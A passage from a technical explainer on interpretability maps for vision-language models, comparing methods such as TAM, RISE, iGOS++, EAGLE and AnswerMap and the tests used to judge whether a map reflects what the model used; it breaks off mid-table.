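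Predictive Context Residualization then subtracts a context map, much as TAM does, but weights the earlier words differently. It compares the model's 50 most likely next words at an earlier position with those at the target's position. The overlap r between the two lists ranges from 0 to 1 and depends most on the words near the top. The earlier word's weight is proportional to 1 − r, so a word with an overlap of 0.1 counts more than twice as much as one with 0.6. Liang and colleagues reason that the map of an unrelated word is less likely to contain evidence for the target. TAM instead gives the largest weights to the most closely related words. In the caption with both boards, Predictive Context Residualization would probably leave more of the surfboard in the map for "snowboard" than TAM would.

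The combined method, ERCR, had a higher F1-IoU than TAM on all nine models they tested, which had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, and on all three datasets. These are some of the COCO results, with TAM's score first:

| Model | Object overlap | Dark area for function words | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 27.4% → 29.4% | 68.4% → 91.6% | 39.1% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.7% → 30.6% | 61.4% → 87.3% | 38.1% → 45.3% |
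| InternVL2.5-8B | 20.0% → 32.2% | 66.5% → 73.2% | 30.7% → 44.7% |

On Qwen2-VL-2B, the context subtraction alone reached an F1-IoU of 41.8 per cent and the averaging alone 36.7 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for a version with neither. But the subtraction also removes much of the evidence on the object itself. In a sample of 479 object words, it removed 58 per cent of the total score inside the object's outline and 83 per cent of the score outside it. ERCR needs three passes through the model instead of one and took 1.93 seconds per image, compared with 1.61 for TAM.

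### Conflicting results on LLaVA-1.5

How well TAM works seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues tested whether the highest point of its map lay inside the named object's box:

| Model | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 57.8% |

TAM showed the same weakness in the deletion and insertion tests. On LLaVA-1.5, the average probability of the word was lower when Chen and colleagues restored regions in TAM's order (0.386) than when they removed them in that order (0.416). A useful map should give the opposite result, as TAM's maps did on the other models. Chen and colleagues suggest that TAM works only on stronger models because it relies on activations instead of a causal link to the output, but they did not test this explanation.

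It is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Li, Wang and colleagues found almost the same object overlap for LLaVA-1.5-7B as for Qwen2-VL-2B, and Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's image positions decoded to the correct word far more often than Qwen2-VL-2B's. Neither study used Qwen2.5-VL, but both suggest that LLaVA-1.5 is not unusually hard to decode.

Part of the conflict may come from the scores, because one bright token outside the object can fail the highest-point test while barely changing the overlap. The layer could also matter, since TAM apparently uses the last layer, about seven layers after the one where LLaVA-1.5 decoded best. The LLaVA-1.5 scores are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests a sample of only 77 words, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 18 and 53 per cent. Scoring the same words with both measures at each layer would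 help explain the conflict. Until then, a TAM map for LLaVA-1.5's false snowboard needs checking with another method.

### Information present and information used

A patch that decodes to "dog" shows that the model has information about a dog at that position, but not that the model used it to answer. For example, Neo and colleagues found that several background positions in a photograph of apples decoded to number words, which might refer to the number of apples. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description. The number words also remained in the readout afterwards, so they may have come from the language model rather than the image.

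TAM's map is even less directly connected to the answer, because the image states output by the last layer cannot affect the answer. A last-layer map can explain the answer only if it resembles the earlier states that attention drew information from.

When an object is really in the picture, hiding the decoded regions tends to lower the probability of the object word. Liang and colleagues kept the caption fixed and hid the tenth of the image that scored highest on each map. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the word's log-probability fell by 1.21 on average with ERCR's map and by 0.94 with TAM's, so its probability typically fell to about 30 and 39 per cent of the original value, respectively. They ran this test on four models, but not on LLaVA-1.5.

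Neo and colleagues also used attention knockout to test how the information reaches the answer. When they stopped LLaVA-1.5's final position from attending to the object and its adjacent tokens in every layer, performance on open questions fell to 67 per cent of its original level, so many answers, but not all, needed this direct route. Earlier knockout experiments on LLaVA models found that blocking the final position's access to the image had almost no effect, but they blocked only nine layers at a time. Another difference is that Neo and colleagues started the answer with "It is a", which may have left more of the image reading to the final position.

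Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model answers wrongly despite having the right information. They asked about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. To check whether the image tokens inside the object's box contained the correct answer, they calculated the share of competing answers that ranked below it. For example, if "yellow" ranked above eight of ten other colours at a patch, the patch scored 0.8. They used a small classifier to predict from the scores across all layers whether evidence for the correct answer was present, and a similar one to check for the object itself. Both classifiers gave positive results for 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

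Because such classifiers make mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. They made the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it, and measured how often the classifiers then missed the evidence:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original images ÷ miss rate on degraded images)

For LLaVA-1.6, the miss rate on the original images was 15.6 per cent. The published bound of 77.5 per cent implies a miss rate of about 69 per cent on the degraded images. For Qwen2.5-VL, the bound was 61.0 per cent. The calculation assumes that the classifiers would miss at least as often if the evidence were absent. This assumption could fail if they rely on typical colours, because they could predict "red" from a visible fire engine even when the model has not encoded its actual colour.

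The classifiers also had an advantage over the VLM because they were given the box to examine, so some of the evidence counted as unused may be evidence the VLM could not find. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention on the object, they corrected errors twice as often when evidence had been detected as when it had not, which suggests that the VLM could have used some of that evidence.

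These were errors about the attributes of real objects. With a hallucinated object, the decoded information can itself be wrong. Nick Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the confidence of such readouts to detect hallucinated objects and edit them out. If the patches on the surfboard decode to "snowboard", the misreading is present before the model processes the question. This doesn't show that the misreading caused the "Yes", since the model might have given the same answer from the text alone.

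## Maps made by changing the image and watching the answer

Attention weights, gradients and decoded words can suggest which regions an answer depends on. Perturbation methods test this more directly by altering the image, running the model again and recording how the probability of the answer changes. Most need only the model's output probabilities. They alter the image before the vision encoder mixes the patches, so the map refers directly to pixels, whatever encoders or resolutions the model uses.

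### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the simplest version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. To find out, they moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a VLM, the score of a region r is the drop in the answer's probability when the square hides it:

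score(r) = p(answer | full image) − p(answer | image with r hidden)

If hiding the surfboard lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.30, the surfboard scores 0.60. If hiding a patch of sand lowers it to 0.88, the sand scores 0.02. A negative score means the region made the answer less likely. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for each cell and one for the full image.

The size of the square affects the map. A small square may leave enough of the surfboard visible to keep the answer unchanged, while a large one may also hide the man's arm. Overlapping squares give a smoother map but require more runs of the model. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a square of 64 by 64 pixels across images of 224 by 224 pixels in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 441 positions if the square stays inside the image.

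### RISE

The method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), hides many parts of the image at once:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, so that the cell edges fall in different places each time.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the probability p of the target.
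4. Repeat this with thousands of masks and combine the results.

The score of a pixel x is

S(x) = Σ_i p_i × M_i(x) ÷ (N × average mask value)

where N is the number of masks and M_i(x) is 1 if mask i keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the masks' soft edges, this is simply the average probability over all masks that keep the pixel.

Suppose an image has only two regions, and the four possible masks give these results:

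| Visible regions | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Surfboard and sand | 0.9 |
| Surfboard | 0.8 |
| Sand | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The surfboard scores (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85 and the sand scores (0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.55. Showing the sand raises the average by only 0.10, from 0.45 to 0.55, even though 0.55 looks like a high score. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only in comparison with each other.

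Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse masks because hiding single pixels at random can change a model's output erratically. Even a 7 by 7 grid allows 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) masks, so they sampled 4,000 for one image classifier and 8,000 for another. Some of the maps were still noisy, especially when the image contained objects of different sizes.

Researchers can also apply RISE to a captioning model by fixing the earlier words and recording the probability of the next one. This gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street". The same procedure works for a word the model did not generate, so researchers can make a map for "No" after the model has answered "Yes".

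### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary if hiding it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when shown only that region. Occlusion measures necessity, so it can miss a sufficient region when the image contains the same evidence twice, because hiding one copy leaves the other visible.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a VLM answers "Yes" to two questions with these probabilities:

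| Visible dogs | "Is there a dog?" | "Are there two dogs?" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Left | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.02 |

For the first question, each dog is sufficient but neither is necessary. Occlusion gives each dog a score of 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01, so the map is almost blank even though the answer depends entirely on the dogs. For the second question, each dog is necessary, with an occlusion score of 0.90, but neither is sufficient, so a map of sufficient regions would leave out both.

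RISE would find both dogs for the first question, because many of its masks hide one dog and show the other. The average probability is 0.975 when the left dog is visible and 0.50 when it is hidden. Occlusion would also find them if the square were large enough to cover both.

Redundant evidence is common in image classifiers. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review, a team at Oregon State University describes dividing each of 5,000 photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and searching for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a classifier's original confidence. For about 80 per cent of the photographs, a fifth of the image or less was enough. About 30 per cent had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch.

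The team also asked people to predict how a classifier would respond to partly hidden images with several sufficient sets. Ordinary heatmaps did not help them significantly. A diagram showing several sufficient sets and the effect of removing patches from each raised their accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent. A single map can therefore make readers wrongly think that the model depends on one region.

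Both tests have side effects, because hiding part of an image may introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might identify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. In the same way, if a researcher shows only the surfboard on a white background, the model might treat the background as snow. The surfboard region would then appear sufficient for "snowboard" because of the white background.

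### Optimizing a mask with iGOS++

Instead of trying fixed squares or random masks, iGOS++ searches for a small region that is both necessary and sufficient. Xing and colleagues adapted it from image classifiers to VLMs. The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it with the fully blurred baseline:

Φ(M) = M × original image + (1 − M) × baseline image

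The method looks for the mask that minimizes

f(Φ(M)) − f(Φ(1 − M)) + g(M)

g(M) = λ₁ × ‖1 − M‖₁ + λ₂ × e^(−γt) × ‖1 − M‖₂ + λ₃ × BTV(M)

Here f is the summed log-probability of the answer tokens that depend on the image, and t counts the optimization steps. The default weights are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 10. Each term pushes the mask in a different direction:

- f(Φ(M)) is the target's score after the mask has blurred the chosen region. Making it small favours necessary regions.
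- f(Φ(1 − M)) is the score when only the chosen region is sharp. The minus sign makes the search favour a high score, and therefore sufficient regions.
- ‖1 − M‖₁ adds up how much of the image the mask blurs, which keeps the region small.
- ‖1 − M‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of 1 − M. It also discourages blurring, but its weight shrinks as the search proceeds.
- BTV (bilateral total variation) penalizes abrupt changes in the mask between neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

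In the earlier example, f was −0.22 for the full image and −2.30 for the baseline. Suppose that blurring the surfboard lowers f to −2.10, and that showing only the surfboard gives −0.40. The first two terms add up to −2.10 − (−0.40) = −1.70. For a patch of sand, the same two scores might be −0.25 and −2.20, which gives 1.95. The search favors the surfboard because its total is lower.

Under this convention, important pixels have low values of M, so the map to display is 1 − M. Xing and colleagues call M itself the heatmap, so anyone who reimplements the method should check whether high or low values mark the important pixels before interpreting the colours.

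#### Keeping the mask smooth

The BTV term adds up the changes in the mask across the image:

BTV(M) = Σ_u exp(−(∇I(u))² ÷ σ²) × |∇M(u)|^β

∇I(u) is the change in the image's colour at pixel u, ∇M(u) is the change in the mask, and σ and β are settings. Within the surfboard, the colour hardly changes, so the exponential factor is close to 1 and any jump in the mask is penalised heavily. At the surfboard's edge, the colour changes sharply, so the factor falls towards zero and a jump in the mask is penalised little.

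The penalty discourages scattered masks, but it also makes the map follow visible outlines. A bright area shaped like the surfboard is therefore weak evidence that the model used the whole surfboard, since the penalty favours that shape even if one end was enough for the answer.

#### Avoiding poor solutions

The search changes the mask in small steps, following the gradient of the objective. It can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a very different mask would be better. This family builds on Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 mask method, which often had this problem. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced I-GOS, which reduces the problem by adding up gradients from several images on a straight line between the original and the baseline.

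This helps in cases like the earlier surfboard example, where the gradient at the original image was zero even though the answer depended on the surfboard. Once blurring weakens the board-shaped evidence enough, the gradient is no longer zero, so the sum captures the surfboard's influence.

I-GOS measured only the effect of removing the region. According to the Oregon State review, it sometimes found adversarial masks, which disrupt the model's recognition of an object without covering the features the model normally uses. Showing only the masked part then did not restore the answer. iGOS++ added the sufficiency terms to prevent this. The original iGOS++ optimizes one mask for removal, another for restoration, and their product. Xing and colleagues optimize a single mask for both purposes, which cut the average time from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds per sample but gave slightly worse results on most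 of their tests.

They also use graduated non-convexity, which starts with a simpler version of a problem and gradually changes it into the real one. The ‖1 − M‖₂ term is meant to make the early stages closer to a convex problem, which has no misleading local optima. With their decay rate of 0.2, the term's weight falls to about 14 per cent of its starting value after 10 steps and 2 per cent after 20. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, the term helped a little on MMVP and made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Making it ten times as strong worsened the results considerably, so the weight has to be chosen carefully for a new model.

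#### Several encoders and resolutions

For a model with several vision encoders, such as Cambrian, Xing and colleagues apply one mask to the image before any encoder processes it. Every encoder then receives the same change, so there is no need to align the encoders' internal features. If the model also processes enlarged crops, Xing and colleagues crop the mask in the same way as the image. The resulting map is defined over the original image, but computing it still requires gradients through the encoders and the language model.

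The Oregon State review describes a classifier, trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, that sometimes relied on printed characters near the edge of the picture. Grad-CAM had pointed only to the chest in general, but the iGOS++ map highlighted the characters. When the team blurred everything in an image except the character, the classifier still predicted COVID-19. Removing the characters from the training data improved its performance on new images.

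### Searching region by region with EAGLE

EAGLE, Chen and colleagues' method, ranks whole regions instead of optimizing a value for every pixel. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of similarly coloured pixels. A superpixel can follow the curve of a surfboard more closely than a square can, although a striped surfboard may be split into several superpixels.

For a set S of regions and the chosen answer tokens, EAGLE calculates two scores:

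insight(S) = Σ_t p(token t | only S visible)

necessity(S) = Σ_t [1 − p(token t | S hidden)]

F(S) = insight(S) + necessity(S)

The insight score measures sufficiency. Both calculations use the same question and the same earlier tokens from the original answer. For a single token, F lies between 0 and 2. The best possible set would give the token a probability of 1 when shown alone and 0 when hidden.

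Testing every possible set of 64 regions would take 2⁶⁴ evaluations, so EAGLE uses a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining region and calculate F for every resulting set.
3. Keep the region that gives the highest F.
4. Repeat until every region has a place in the order.

The search evaluates 64 sets in the first round, 63 in the second and so on, for a total of 64 × 65 ÷ 2 = 2,080 evaluations. Chen and colleagues count each evaluation as one inference. But each one needs an image that shows only the set S and another that hides S, so the number of masked images can reach 4,160.

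#### Two dogs in the greedy search

For the question "Is there a dog?" in the two-dog photograph, assume that the background makes no difference. The left dog has an insight score of 0.97 and a necessity score of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, so F is 1.00. The right dog has the same score. The background scores 0.03 + (1 − 0.98) = 0.05. If the search picks the left dog first, the next round gives

- left dog and right dog: 0.98 + (1 − 0.03) = 1.95
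- left dog and background: 0.97 + (1 − 0.97) = 1.00

The right dog comes second because the necessity score is now computed from images in which the left dog is already hidden, so EAGLE finds the evidence that occlusion missed.

The example also shows why the objective needs both scores. In the first round, the necessity score alone would barely separate a dog from the background (0.03 against 0.02). For the question "Are there two dogs?", the insight score barely separates them (0.05 against 0.02), but the necessity score separates them clearly (0.95 against 0.05). In an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leaving out insight mainly worsened insertion, and leaving out necessity mainly worsened deletion.

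#### From the order to a map

EAGLE converts the order into brightness by giving the first region a score of 0 and lowering the score at each later step:

A_i = A_(i−1) − |F(first i regions) − F(first i − 1 regions)|

Chen and colleagues use this rule in their pseudocode. The left dog scores 0. Adding the right dog changes F by 0.95, so the right dog scores −0.95. Adding the background changes nothing, so the background also scores −0.95. After the scores are rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, the left dog is fully bright and the right dog is as dark as the background, although both dogs support the answer equally well. When an image may contain redundant evidence, the order of the regions and the changes in F are more informative than the finished map.

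A greedy search also never reverses a choice, so it can miss a better combination. It is guaranteed to get reasonably close to the best result if each added region contributes less as the set grows, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may not have this property. For example, if a snowboard claim depends on the thick suit, the grey sky and the surfboard together, that combination could be hard to find when no single one of them changes the probability at first.

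Reducing the number of regions to 36 cuts the search from 2,080 evaluations to 666. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this slightly worsened the insertion score and left the deletion score almost unchanged.

### Asking about strips of the image with AnswerMap

*AnswerMap*, published in September 2026, measures sufficiency with far fewer runs. Its input is a query, such as "a snowboard". The method has four steps:

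1. Cut the image into K horizontal bands, or rows, and separately into K vertical bands, or columns.
2. Show the model each band alone and ask whether the queried thing is present, with "Yes" or "No" as the only permitted answers.
3. Calculate p(yes) from the logits of the two answers, without generating any text.
4. Multiply each row's probability by each column's to fill a K by K map: M(i, j) = p_row(i) × p_column(j).

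A cell is bright only if both its row and its column give a high probability. Suppose that K is 2, that the top row gives 0.9 and the bottom row 0.1, and that the left column gives 0.2 and the right column 0.8:

| | Left column (0.2) | Right column (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Bottom row (0.1) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The map places the object at the top right, although the model never received only that quarter of the image. With K = 8, the same procedure fills 64 cells from 16 runs.

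#### False cells

Multiplying rows by columns goes wrong when the query matches two objects in different rows and columns. Suppose one dog is at the top left and the other at the bottom right. Both rows and both columns contain a dog, so all four bands might give 0.9:

| | Left column (0.9) | Right column (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.81 (dog) | 0.81 (empty) |
| Bottom row (0.9) | 0.81 (empty) | 0.81 (dog) |

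Two cells are as bright as the dogs even though they contain nothing. The map would be identical if the dogs were at the top right and bottom left. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Two objects in the same row don't cause this problem, because only one row is bright and the columns separate them. A researcher can check a suspicious pair of cells by showing the model each cell on its own.

#### Combining coprime grids

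Using more, thinner bands locates an object more precisely, but each band may contain too little context for the model to recognise the object. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the maps agreed best with the places where the model itself pointed when there were 6 bands in each direction, and the agreement had almost disappeared with 40.

AnswerMap can combine several grids with wide bands to get finer positions. It enlarges each map to 64 by 64 cells, rescales it to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the maps together. A grid with 3 bands in each direction and another with 5 take 2 × (3 + 5) = 16 runs in total, the same as a single grid with 8. Because 3 and 5 have no common divisor above 1, none of the boundaries inside the image coincide, and the two grids together divide the image's height into seven strips.

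For example, the middle third of the image extends from 1/3 to 2/3 of its height, and the second fifth from 1/5 to 2/5. If only these two rows give a high probability, the product is bright only between 1/3 and 2/5, a strip one fifteenth of the height. Each run still shows the model at least a fifth of the image. Grids with 2, 4 and 8 bands take 28 runs but produce only eight strips in each direction, because every boundary in the coarser grids is also a boundary in the finest.

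The false cells remain, since the combined map is still a product of rows and columns. Rescaling also sets the brightest cell in every map to 1 unless the map is completely flat, so the combined map could have a bright spot even if no band gave a probability above 0.02. Someone checking whether an object is present at all should look at the values before rescaling.

### Whether AnswerMap explains the original answer

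Occlusion, RISE, iGOS++ and EAGLE keep the original question and measure how changes to the image affect a chosen answer. AnswerMap changes both the image and the question. A high probability for a band means that the model reports the object when given that band alone, but it does not establish that the same evidence produced the answer to the full photograph.

The map can differ from the cause of the original answer in both directions. A VLM might report a snowboard in the full photograph because of its language prior. Given a strip with the surfboard but little of the sea, it might then misidentify the surfboard as a snowboard. The map would be bright on the surfboard even though the surfboard had no effect on the original answer. Conversely, the VLM might report a snowboard because the photograph combines a thick suit, a grey sky and a long board. If no strip contains enough of this combination,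 the map stays dark although the image did cause the answer. The map could fail in the same way for the question "Are there two dogs?" when no column contains both dogs.

For the same model, photograph and query, the map is also the same whether the model originally answered "Yes" or "No". This is useful for finding objects before the model has answered, but it limits what the map can explain afterwards.

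*AnswerMap* argues that its map must depend on the image because of how the map is made. The model answers the same question about every strip, with no information about the strip's position, so the language prior should raise or lower all the probabilities together, and only differences between the strips can move the bright spot. In the paper's control, a blank image did produce a flat map. Even if the map depends on the image, however, the original answer could still have come from the text alone. The prior may also interact with what a strip shows, since a strip of snow could raise the model's probability for a snowboard even if the strip doesn't show one.

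A better test of the explanation is to hide the highlighted region in the full image and repeat the original question. As reported earlier, hiding the eighth of the image that AnswerMap scored highest often changed Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers. AnswerMap can therefore often identify regions that matter to the answer, but each map still needs this check before it counts as an explanation.

### Cost and access

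The methods differ widely in how many runs they need and what access they require:

| Method | Computation for one map | Required access |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 8 by 8 grid | 65 runs | Probability of the answer |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 runs in the original tests | Probability of the target |
| iGOS++ | Repeated runs forwards and backwards | Gradients |
| EAGLE, 64 regions | 2,080 evaluations of F | Probabilities of chosen tokens in a fixed answer |
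| AnswerMap, K = 8 | 16 runs | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as first token |

The gap grows with finer maps. Going from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 cells raises the number of runs from 65 to 257 for occlusion and from 16 to 32 for AnswerMap. EAGLE with 256 regions would need 32,896 evaluations.

Chen and colleagues measured time and memory for maps of single words on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | Time | Memory |
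|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 435.6 seconds | 18.0 GB |
| iGOS++ | 53.1 seconds | 82.1 GB |
| Token Activation Map | 4.9 seconds | 18.8 GB |

EAGLE is slow because it processes many altered images, but it stores no gradients and fits on a much smaller GPU than iGOS++. These times can't be compared directly with those from other studies, which use different models, hardware and settings. In *AnswerMap*'s measurements, one map took 0.41 seconds on Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 1.80 seconds for occlusion, and 1.25 seconds on a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 5.90 seconds for occlusion.

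AnswerMap also works on some commercial models. The paper reports running it on GPT-6 Sol, a closed model, through an interface that returns the probabilities of the first answer token. The query described a truck with the number 14 on a snow bank. A single 8 by 8 grid highlighted two trucks in the same rows, and a combination of grids that took 58 calls narrowed the map to the correct truck. The GPT-6 Sol run is an illustration on a few images, and the paper's measured results come from open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters.

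Occlusion can use the same interface if the answer is a single "Yes" or "No". Explaining a later word in a caption is harder, because the service must also let the researcher hold the earlier words fixed and read the probability of the next one. If a service returns only text, the researcher can still hide a region and check whether the answer changes, but can't see small changes in probability.

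A practical approach to the surfboard photograph would be to use AnswerMap's 16 runs to find a candidate region, then hide that region in the full image and ask the original question again. Hiding another region of the same size would test whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the model still reports a snowboard with the candidate region hidden, other regions may also support that answer. A search like EAGLE's, which keeps earlier regions hidden while it tests new ones, could find them.

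## Testing whether a map shows what the model used

Researchers can test one bright region of a map by hiding that part of the image and repeating the question. To test how the map ranks all the regions, they hide more and more of the image in order of the map's scores and measure how the probability of the answer changes. They also compare maps with object locations and check whether a map changes when they change the image, the model or the word.

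### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests together with RISE. Deletion starts from the full image and hides regions from the highest score to the lowest. If the map ranks the regions well, the probability of the target falls early. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. With n equal steps and a probability of p_k after step k, the area is

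area = (1 ÷ n) × (½ p_0 + p_1 + … + p_(n−1) + ½ p_n)

Here is an example with four steps:

| Share of image hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Insertion starts from the baseline image and restores regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. If the probability rises through 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion area is 0.70.

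An area means little on its own. If the probability stays at 0.77 whatever the researcher hides, every map has a deletion and insertion score of 0.77. Some studies therefore rescale the area so that the full image counts as 1 and the baseline as 0:

normalized area = (area − p_baseline) ÷ (p_full − p_baseline)

In the example, the map's deletion score becomes (0.30 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25 and the random order's becomes 0.56.

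The gap between insertion and deletion is easier to interpret. With a random order, both tests show the model random parts of the image, so the gap is zero on average. Reversing a map's order swaps its two scores, because hiding the lowest-ranked half produces the same picture as restoring the highest-ranked half. A negative gap therefore means the order is worse than random and the reversed map would do better. Both rules require the two tests to use the same fill for hidden regions. They provide a rough check on published results that don't include a random-order baseline.

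### The pointing game

The pointing game is the most common test of localization. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the named object's box or, in a stricter version, inside its outline. The score is the share of hits. Chen and colleagues ran this test alongside deletion and insertion on object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions:

| Method | Hit in box | Hit in outline | Insertion | Deletion |
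|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.7% | 11.7% | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| iGOS++ | 66.2% | 55.8% | 0.409 | 0.381 |
| EAGLE | 80.5% | 77.9% | 0.640 | 0.205 |

iGOS++ found the object far more often than LLaVA-CAM, but their insertion scores were almost the same. A map can even pass the pointing game without any connection to the VLM. An ordinary object detector would find the surfboard in the example photograph, whether the VLM mentioned it because of the image or because the previous words were "a man carrying a". A faithful map can also fail. If a VLM mentions a laptop because it sees a cat, the map should highlight the cat, even when there is a laptop elsewhere in the picture. For a hallucinated object, there is no box to hit at all.

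Pointing scores also need the image's centre as a baseline, because photographers tend to place their subject near the middle. In *AnswerMap*'s tests, the centre lay inside the correct box in 40.5 per cent of cases on RefCOCOg, a set of object descriptions, and in 58.1 per cent on CAVE, a set of visual anomalies. A random point did so in about a quarter of cases. The average position of Qwen3-VL-4B's attention map fell inside the box in 40.0 and 57.2 per cent of cases, no better than the centre.

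### Controls with random regions, other images and random weights

Hiding any part of an image can change an answer, so a deletion result needs to be compared with the result of hiding random regions of the same size. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, hiding a random eighth of the image changed 8.2 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers. The figure fell to 3.3 per cent when the random cells had to avoid the regions chosen by all the methods in the test. The first control sometimes hides the relevant text by chance, while the second mostly measures the effect of disturbing the image.

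Replacing the image with a blank one tests whether a map has a fixed bright spot that comes from the question or the grid, and replacing it with a photograph from another example tests whether the map follows the picture. AnswerMap's agreement with the model's original point fell to chance with either replacement. With the other photograph, the map's average position was further from that point than the image centre was (22 against 19 per cent of the diagonal), because the map followed the new picture.

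In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a control in which they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones and made the map again. If the new map looks the same, it cannot reflect what the model learned. This control is especially useful for iGOS++, whose smoothness penalty favours visible outlines. In a VLM, a researcher can randomize the decoder and leave the vision encoder intact to test how much the map depends on the part that writes the answer.

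### Maps for absent objects

A map for a word can be bright even though nothing in the image matches the word, as in the "cat" maps that highlighted a dog. Bilgiç and colleagues measured this on 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. They made maps for objects in the photographs and for absent objects, and calculated how well each map matched the outlines (100 per cent is a perfect match):

| Method and model | Present object | Absent object |
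|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.7% | 40.9% |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 44.7% | 33.8% |
| Chefer's method, CLIP | 48.7% | 44.9% |
| Chefer's method, SigLIP | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.7% | 59.5% |

Some overlap would occur by chance, because any bright area is likely to touch a large object. But with Chefer's method on SigLIP, the overlap was almost the same whichever word was used. A high localization score for "dog" is therefore weak evidence unless the score for an absent object is much lower.

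Their remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes from the word's vector the directions it shares with related words, which for "cat" might include "dog". Averaged over nine combinations of method and model, it raised the overlap for present objects from 48.2 to 51.6 per cent but left the overlap for absent objects at about 40 per cent. A score for how well the maps separate present from absent objects, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.71 to 0.76.

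The study did not cover VLMs that write answers, but the control is easy to apply to them. A researcher can make one map for "snowboard" and another for a word the model does not report, such as "umbrella". If both maps are equally bright on the surfboard before rescaling, the brightness is weak evidence that the model used the surfboard to report "snowboard". "Skateboard" would be a poor choice of second word, because the model may have confused the surfboard with a skateboard too.

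### The sign test

Deletion scores average over many steps and images, so they can hide cases in which the brightest region works against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for such cases directly. They take the feature x\* with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and remove it:

ΔC = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without x\*)

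The map fails if ΔC and the map's score for x\* have opposite signs. Suppose a map gives the surfboard a score of +0.8, but hiding the surfboard raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.70. Then ΔC is −0.10, so the map's positive score wrongly marks the surfboard as evidence for "Yes".

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on nine datasets, two of which contain questions about images. Because the result can depend on how a feature is removed, they averaged the results of deleting it from the input, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with an empty token or vector. Raw attention did worst, and multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the number of failures. This fits how the methods work, since attention weights are never negative and so cannot show that a region lowers the probability of an answer.

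The image models in this study, such as LXMERT and VisualBERT, choose from a fixed list of answers, so failure rates may differ in current VLMs. The test also hides only one feature per map. When the evidence is redundant, hiding that feature barely changes the probability, and the sign of such a small change is mostly noise. It makes sense to count a failure only if the change is larger than those from hiding random regions.

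### Results from four comparisons

#### Open questions on MMVP

Xing and colleagues compared four methods on the MMVP questions for which the image clearly mattered. They removed the answer choices so that the models had to reply freely. IIA (Iterated Integrated Attributions) is another gradient-based method, and T-MM is the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf that weights attention by its gradient. The normalized scores were:

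| Method | LLaVA-1.5 deletion | LLaVA-1.5 insertion | LLaVA-OneVision deletion | LLaVA-OneVision insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
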